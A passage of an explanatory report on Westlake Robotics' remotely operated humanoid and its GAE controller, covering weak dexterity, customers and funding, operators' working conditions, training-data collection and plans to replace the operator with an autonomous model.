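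As far as anyone has published, Titan o1's operator has to see a bottle slipping from the robot's hand, on a screen or from across the room, whereas a person holding the bottle would feel it slip and tighten their grip without looking. Li (2026), in *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems*, describes the same gap across the industry and reports that reliable handling requires finer touch sensing, better hands and more precise spatial vision in addition to motion capture. Li's article draws heavily on companies that sell such parts, but the physics supports their claim.

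### Fast legs, clumsy fingers

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, showed how far robots' hands lag behind their legs. Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, reports that a Tiangong Ultra robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds and a robot from Honor in 9.47, against Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, reports a time below nine seconds for Tiangong Ultra, perhaps from a later race. Another Tiangong Ultra ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record.

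Robots at the same event had trouble picking up beans with tweezers and opening jars. Eight of the 51 competitions tested dexterity, with tasks that included connecting cables and assembling power tools. A running robot can place a foot a few centimetres off and recover at the next step, but an error of a few millimetres is enough to miss a bean.

The rules required autonomous robots for basic running races, football, table tennis and dancing, but let teams steer their robots by remote control in weightlifting, kickboxing and jumping. In the work events, a robot under remote control generally earned half the credit for a completed task, so one that always succeeded would score as much on average as an autonomous robot that succeeded half the time. The organisers evidently regard remote control as a stage on the way to autonomy, whereas a rescue team would choose the robot that always succeeds.

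*Exit Stage Left* (The World of Chinese, 2026) describes a robot in a Beijing convenience store that fetches drinks from the refrigerator and sausages from a warming oven but struggles with a bag of crisps. Unlike bottles, which are rigid and come in a few shapes, a crisp packet deforms as soon as the gripper touches it, so the robot has to adjust its grip while lifting.

### What customers are buying

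The proposed uses for Titan o1 include firefighting, mining and rescue, where a robot would replace a person in danger. In August the company listed hazardous industrial inspection, disaster rescue and remote precision assembly as future markets, according to 智东西. The reported uses for its existing orders were research and teaching, data collection and power-line inspection. The company also markets the Westlake o1 for performances and entertainment.

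The two lists differ for technical reasons. A burning building or a collapsed mine is full of stairs and debris, which GAE cannot detect. The arms carry about 3 kilograms, and a common fire extinguisher with 6 kilograms of powder weighs about 9, more than both arms together can hold. Precision assembly depends on the robot's fingers and sense of touch, for which no test results exist. Research, teaching and performance are much easier for the robot, because a fall or a dropped object does little harm and somebody is nearby to pick up whatever fell.

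Of the reported uses, power-line inspection is the closest to dangerous work. It consists largely of walking and looking, which suits a robot with weak hands. Xinhua's *探访国家级“机器人职校”* (2026) describes four-legged robots that already inspect substations in place of people. These compete with humanoids for such work and are harder to knock over. Westlake Robotics does not say whether its inspection robots are humanoids under remote control or what they have inspected so far.

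Westlake Robotics sells mainly to laboratories and stages, which is not unusual for a humanoid maker. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Fortune (2026) that most humanoids are still for show and cannot cope with messy, unpredictable places. Cailianshe's *机器人“实习基地”揭秘* (2026), a report from a national robot testing centre in Hangzhou, finds faster progress in structured settings such as logistics and industrial inspection than in homes, where safety, cost and long-term reliability hold robots back.

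Investors have shown more interest than customers. Westlake Robotics raised 500 million yuan in four rounds within six months. Gasgoo's *Henan State-Owned Capital Invests in a Humanoid Robotics Project from Westlake University* (2026) reports that a fund belonging to the state-owned Henan Investment Group was the sole investor in the third round, in June, and put in more than 100 million yuan. Haiyuan Capital led the fourth round, of nearly 100 million, which the company announced on 12 August. That leaves roughly 300 million for the first two rounds. The company plans to spend the latest money on a single model for the whole body and a training centre for specialists.

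Reports differ on the value of orders. 智东西 and Gasgoo both put it at nearly 100 million yuan, while an English-language interview gives "hundreds of millions". The interview's figure may be a translation error, since Chinese counts large sums in units of 亿 (100 million), and "nearly 100 million" (近亿) and "several hundred million" (数亿) differ by one character. The lower figure is safer, but the two reports that give it appeared a day apart, contain much the same information and probably both come from the company's announcement.

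Even 100 million yuan would buy only a few hundred robots. At the catalogue's unconfirmed price of 60,000 dollars, or about 406,000 yuan, it would buy 246. At 180,000 yuan, the price Fortune gives for a basic EngineAI humanoid, it would buy 556. The market researcher IDC, whose figures Li cites, counted almost 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, so the company's orders would equal 1 to 2 per cent of that total. The share would be smaller if part of the money is for software licences or services, and the orders may not yet have been delivered or paid for.

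The US, a large market, may be closing to foreign-made humanoids. According to Gil, the US Federal Communications Commission moved in July 2026 to ban their import over cybersecurity and supply-chain risks.

### The operators' working day

Some of the company's orders are for data collection, because other developers need recordings of robots at work. Collecting this data has created a new kind of job, in which people repeat everyday actions so that a network can learn from them. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre with 40 trainers, with an average age of just over 20. They practise with robots in imitation factories, shops, offices and homes and produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. That is about 500 per trainer, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day. Others then check, clean and label the recordings.

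Operators' work is monotonous and can cause pain. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. DigiconAsia, summarising an investigation by others, reports that operators at Tesla wore motion-capture suits and VR headsets for seven-hour shifts, earned between 25 and 48 US dollars an hour and complained of neck and back pain.

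Whole-body copying is physically demanding because the operator, unlike someone using a joystick, has to make every movement at full size, usually with nothing to lean on. When the robot rests its forearms on a workbench, the operator has to hold their own arms in the air in the same position. If a job needs 200 squats, the operator has to do them all. Nobody has published how long Titan o1's operators work at a stretch or how tired they become, but fatigue would limit its use in a rescue that lasts all night. A team could change operators, which would be easier if the robot adapts quickly to anyone, as Wang Donglin says it does.

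Remote work also lets the operator see the robot's surroundings. DigiconAsia describes this problem with household robots made by 1X, whose operators can see inside customers' homes. The company blurs faces and requires the customer's approval for each connection, but researchers argue that these measures do not remove the risk.

Audiences do not always learn that a person is operating the robot. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* recounts a demonstration in which a humanoid hugged a speaker on request while a person with a VR headset controlled it out of sight. Nobody mentioned that the operators had needed intensive training. When Westlake Robotics showed its robot in March, the operator stood in view because the copying was the attraction. The risk of confusion will grow once the company shows robots that can switch between an operator and a program, since both would produce the same kind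 of movement.

### Replacing the operator with a model

To make the robot autonomous, the company plans to keep GAE and replace the person with a "brain" that, according to Gasgoo, combines two kinds of network. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle in the box", and computes what to do next. A world model predicts how the scene will change, for instance that the bottle will tip over if a hand pushes it near the top. The two would pass their output to GAE as action tokens, short codes for movements, which GAE would turn into motor commands.

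With the work divided this way, the "brain" would not have to learn to balance, because GAE already does that. The "brain" could also run much more slowly than GAE. If it made five decisions a second, each would have to cover ten of GAE's control steps. Software could interpolate the steps in between, and GAE has already been trained on interpolated movements because its training data includes stitched recordings.

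The September description of GAE gives human movement as its input and does not explain how it would use tokens. Either another network translates the tokens into human movement, or the company has a version of GAE that takes them directly as input. The "brain" would also need a way to control the fingers.

Foot placement poses a further difficulty. If only the "brain" receives camera images, it has to describe every foothold on a staircase precisely enough for GAE to follow, even though GAE's own errors average several centimetres. Wang and colleagues propose that later work feed camera images or laser measurements into the controller itself. The "brain" could still decide where to go, just as a person climbing stairs does so without consciously choosing the height of each step.

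No one has published a test of the combined system. Wang and colleagues do not mention the "brain" in their account of GAE, and the company's announcements contain no success rates for tasks the robot performs without an operator.

Luo and colleagues have publicly shown the step to autonomy that Westlake Robotics has so far only announced, though for one simple task. They trained a vision-language-action model on their recordings of a remotely controlled G1 putting an apple on a plate, then connected the model to their controller, SONIC, in the operator's place. An operator and a model can use SONIC through the same interface because its encoders turn different inputs into the same short code.

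### How recordings of remote work become training data

During remote work, software can store what the robot's cameras see, what the robot's joints do and how the operator moves in response. Each moment gives an example of the right movement for a particular view. A vision-language-action model can learn from these examples by imitation, which in its simplest form means adjusting the network to reduce:

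training error = average of (predicted movement − operator's movement)²

GAE's format suits this method because the model would learn to output the same kind of human movement that the suit delivers, and GAE would carry it out as before.

A well-known weakness of learning by imitation is that a small mistake puts the model in a situation the operator never got into, where its next decision is likely to be worse. If a model made ten decisions a second and one in 200 was a mistake it could not recover from, it would complete only 37 per cent of tasks that last 20 seconds (0.995 to the power of 200). Recordings in which the operator makes a mistake and corrects it are therefore valuable, and a collection that keeps only perfect attempts leaves them out.

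The recordings also depend on the controller in use. If the robot's hand regularly stops 3 centimetres short, the operator learns to reach 3 centimetres further, and the recordings include that correction. If an update to GAE then removed the error, a model trained on the old recordings would reach too far. The company would have to correct or replace part of its data with each major version.

Wang Donglin argues that whole-body data from real work are the scarce input for such a "brain". The more than 10,000 hours of data behind GAE do not fill this gap, because they record body movements without the camera images, instructions and objects that belong to a task. Zhang Haiwei, the founder of a motion-capture company in Hangzhou, went further, telling Cailianshe that he estimates the stock of directly usable data at close to zero. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest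 language models, by contrast, train on tens of trillions of tokens, much of which people had written for other purposes. Nobody has been keeping a similar record of the forces and joint angles involved in housework.

To collect such data, Westlake Robotics signed an agreement in August 2026 with Longyou, a county in western Zhejiang province. The planned training base is to cover manufacturing, public services and special operations, according to *核心零部件本地化率超85% 浙西小城的“机器人野心”* (汪, 2026). Longyou already makes motors, encoders and other robot parts, and wants places to try out the finished machines. The company intends to use the Westlake o1 in real factories and everyday settings, train its models on the recordings and test the trained models on the same robots. Neither side has published an opening date, the number of robots or a target for the hours of data.

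By a rough calculation, forty operators at such a base, each recording six hours a day, would need 42 working days to reach 10,000 hours. At the hourly pay reported for Tesla's operators, their wages would come to between 250,000 and 480,000 dollars. Pay in Longyou is presumably lower, but robots, repairs and labelling cost extra. A million hours would cost 25 to 48 million dollars in wages alone, or about a third to two thirds of the 500 million yuan the company has raised. The company can therefore afford a collection as long as GAE's, but not one a hundred times longer by the same method. It is not known how many hours a general "brain" needs.

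The base is also limited to recording work that the robot and its operator can already do together. The robot has weak arms, no sense of touch and no perception of steps, which rules out many of the dangerous jobs for which the company most wants data.

### The case for people and simulations

Other developers hope to collect most of their data without a robot. A worker does the job by hand while wearing either gloves and a motion-capture suit or a head-mounted camera. In Cailianshe's comparison, remote control yields data that closely fits the robot used, but robots are expensive and their number limits how fast data can be collected. Recordings of people cost less and should in theory work for many different robots, although software still has to adapt them to each body. Li reports growing sales of head-mounted recorders, and Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*,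 describes how the Chinese industry is mobilising large numbers of people to collect such data.

Zhang argues that data are valuable if they capture a person's real interaction with the world, whether or not a robot was present. He sells motion-capture equipment, so he benefits if developers agree. His company supplied human movements for the martial arts that Unitree's robots performed at the 2026 Spring Festival gala, which shows that the method works for moving the body. But a rehearsed routine mainly tests balance and whole-body movement, so the gala is weak evidence about picking up and handling unfamiliar objects. Cailianshe found no consensus in the industry on which kind of data is worth more.

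GAE strengthens the argument for recording people because it takes human movement as its input, so a worker in a suit and a robot's operator produce the same kind of data. But only the robot can record what happens when a three-fingered hand with no sense of touch tries to grasp an object, and how the scene looks from a camera 1.2 metres above the floor. A person picks up an egg with sensitive fingertips, which the robot lacks, so a perfect copy of that movement might still break the egg. It may make sense to learn the order and purpose of actions from people and the details of contact from robots.

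Simulation is cheaper still, and the GAE controller learned to kick and to recover from blows entirely in simulation. Balance suits this kind of training because the physics of a few rigid body parts on a floor is well understood. Contact between fingers and a soft, slippery or tangled object is much harder to compute. According to Xinhua's report from the Hangzhou centre, models with high success rates in simulation often do far worse in real settings, which is a long-standing problem.

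Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, attributes the problem to hardware. In Dushi Kuaibao's *让机器人学会“干活”* (2026), he says planning and navigation are increasingly mature, but errors from sensors and motors directly limit what robots can do in complex surroundings. If he is right, more data of any kind will bring only limited improvement, because a model can't correct an error that its sensors don't detect.

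His company plans to combine the approaches. Unitree, the Qiantang district of Hangzhou and several partners plan a training ground of about 4,200 square metres that reproduces car factories, warehouses and other workplaces. Developers are to train models in simulation first, then transfer them to real robots, mainly for testing. Westlake Robotics' Longyou plan has similar steps in a different order, starting with recordings of real work. Neither site has produced results that allow a comparison.

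### Moving without an operator

Wang and colleagues report one experiment in which GAE moved a robot with neither an operator nor a "brain". They replaced the operator's movement with the robot's own:

teleoperation: (robot's state, operator's movement) → joint targets
self-reference: (robot's state, robot's own movement) → joint targets

To do this, they used forward kinematics, which calculates where each body part is from the joint angles and the lengths between the joints. They formatted the result as a human movement and gave it to GAE as the target for the next step, fifty times a second.

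If the robot was already walking or dancing, it sometimes continued, even though its target was always its current position and staying put would have matched that target perfectly. Walking could settle into a lasting cycle, and a dance could turn into new movements, such as swaying and wide arm swings, that no recording or operator supplied at the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GAE has learned how natural movements usually continue. They compare the walking to a limit cycle, a repeating motion that a system returns to after a small disturbance. If someone nudges a clock's pendulum, for example, it swings too far for a while and then returns to its usual arc, because friction and the clock's drive balance at only one size of swing. Similarly, a slightly long step might be followed by steps closer to the normal length.

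Something simpler may also contribute to the effect. The target contains velocities as well as positions, so a leg in mid-swing produces a target also in mid-swing. GAE's input also includes the last two seconds of the robot's state. At one full stride per second, that covers two strides, and the network could continue the rhythm from that history. A test with a shorter history would help to separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. They also do not state how often the movement continued, how long it lasted or how often the robot fell.

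They warn against reading the result as evidence of explicit motion planning or fully autonomous movement. The robot had no destination and no information about its surroundings, so it would not have avoided a wall. By contrast, the company claims in its marketing, according to 智东西, that GAE understands the logic behind movements and lets the Westlake o1 make its own decisions about them. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that GAE can sometimes continue a movement that somebody else has started.

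That ability could help when the "brain" is slow or briefly interrupted, because the robot might keep walking smoothly until the next decision arrives. It could also be dangerous, because the robot might walk on with nobody in control if software filled a gap in the motion stream with the robot's own movement. When the stream froze in the developers' earlier test, GAE instead came to rest near the last posture it had received.
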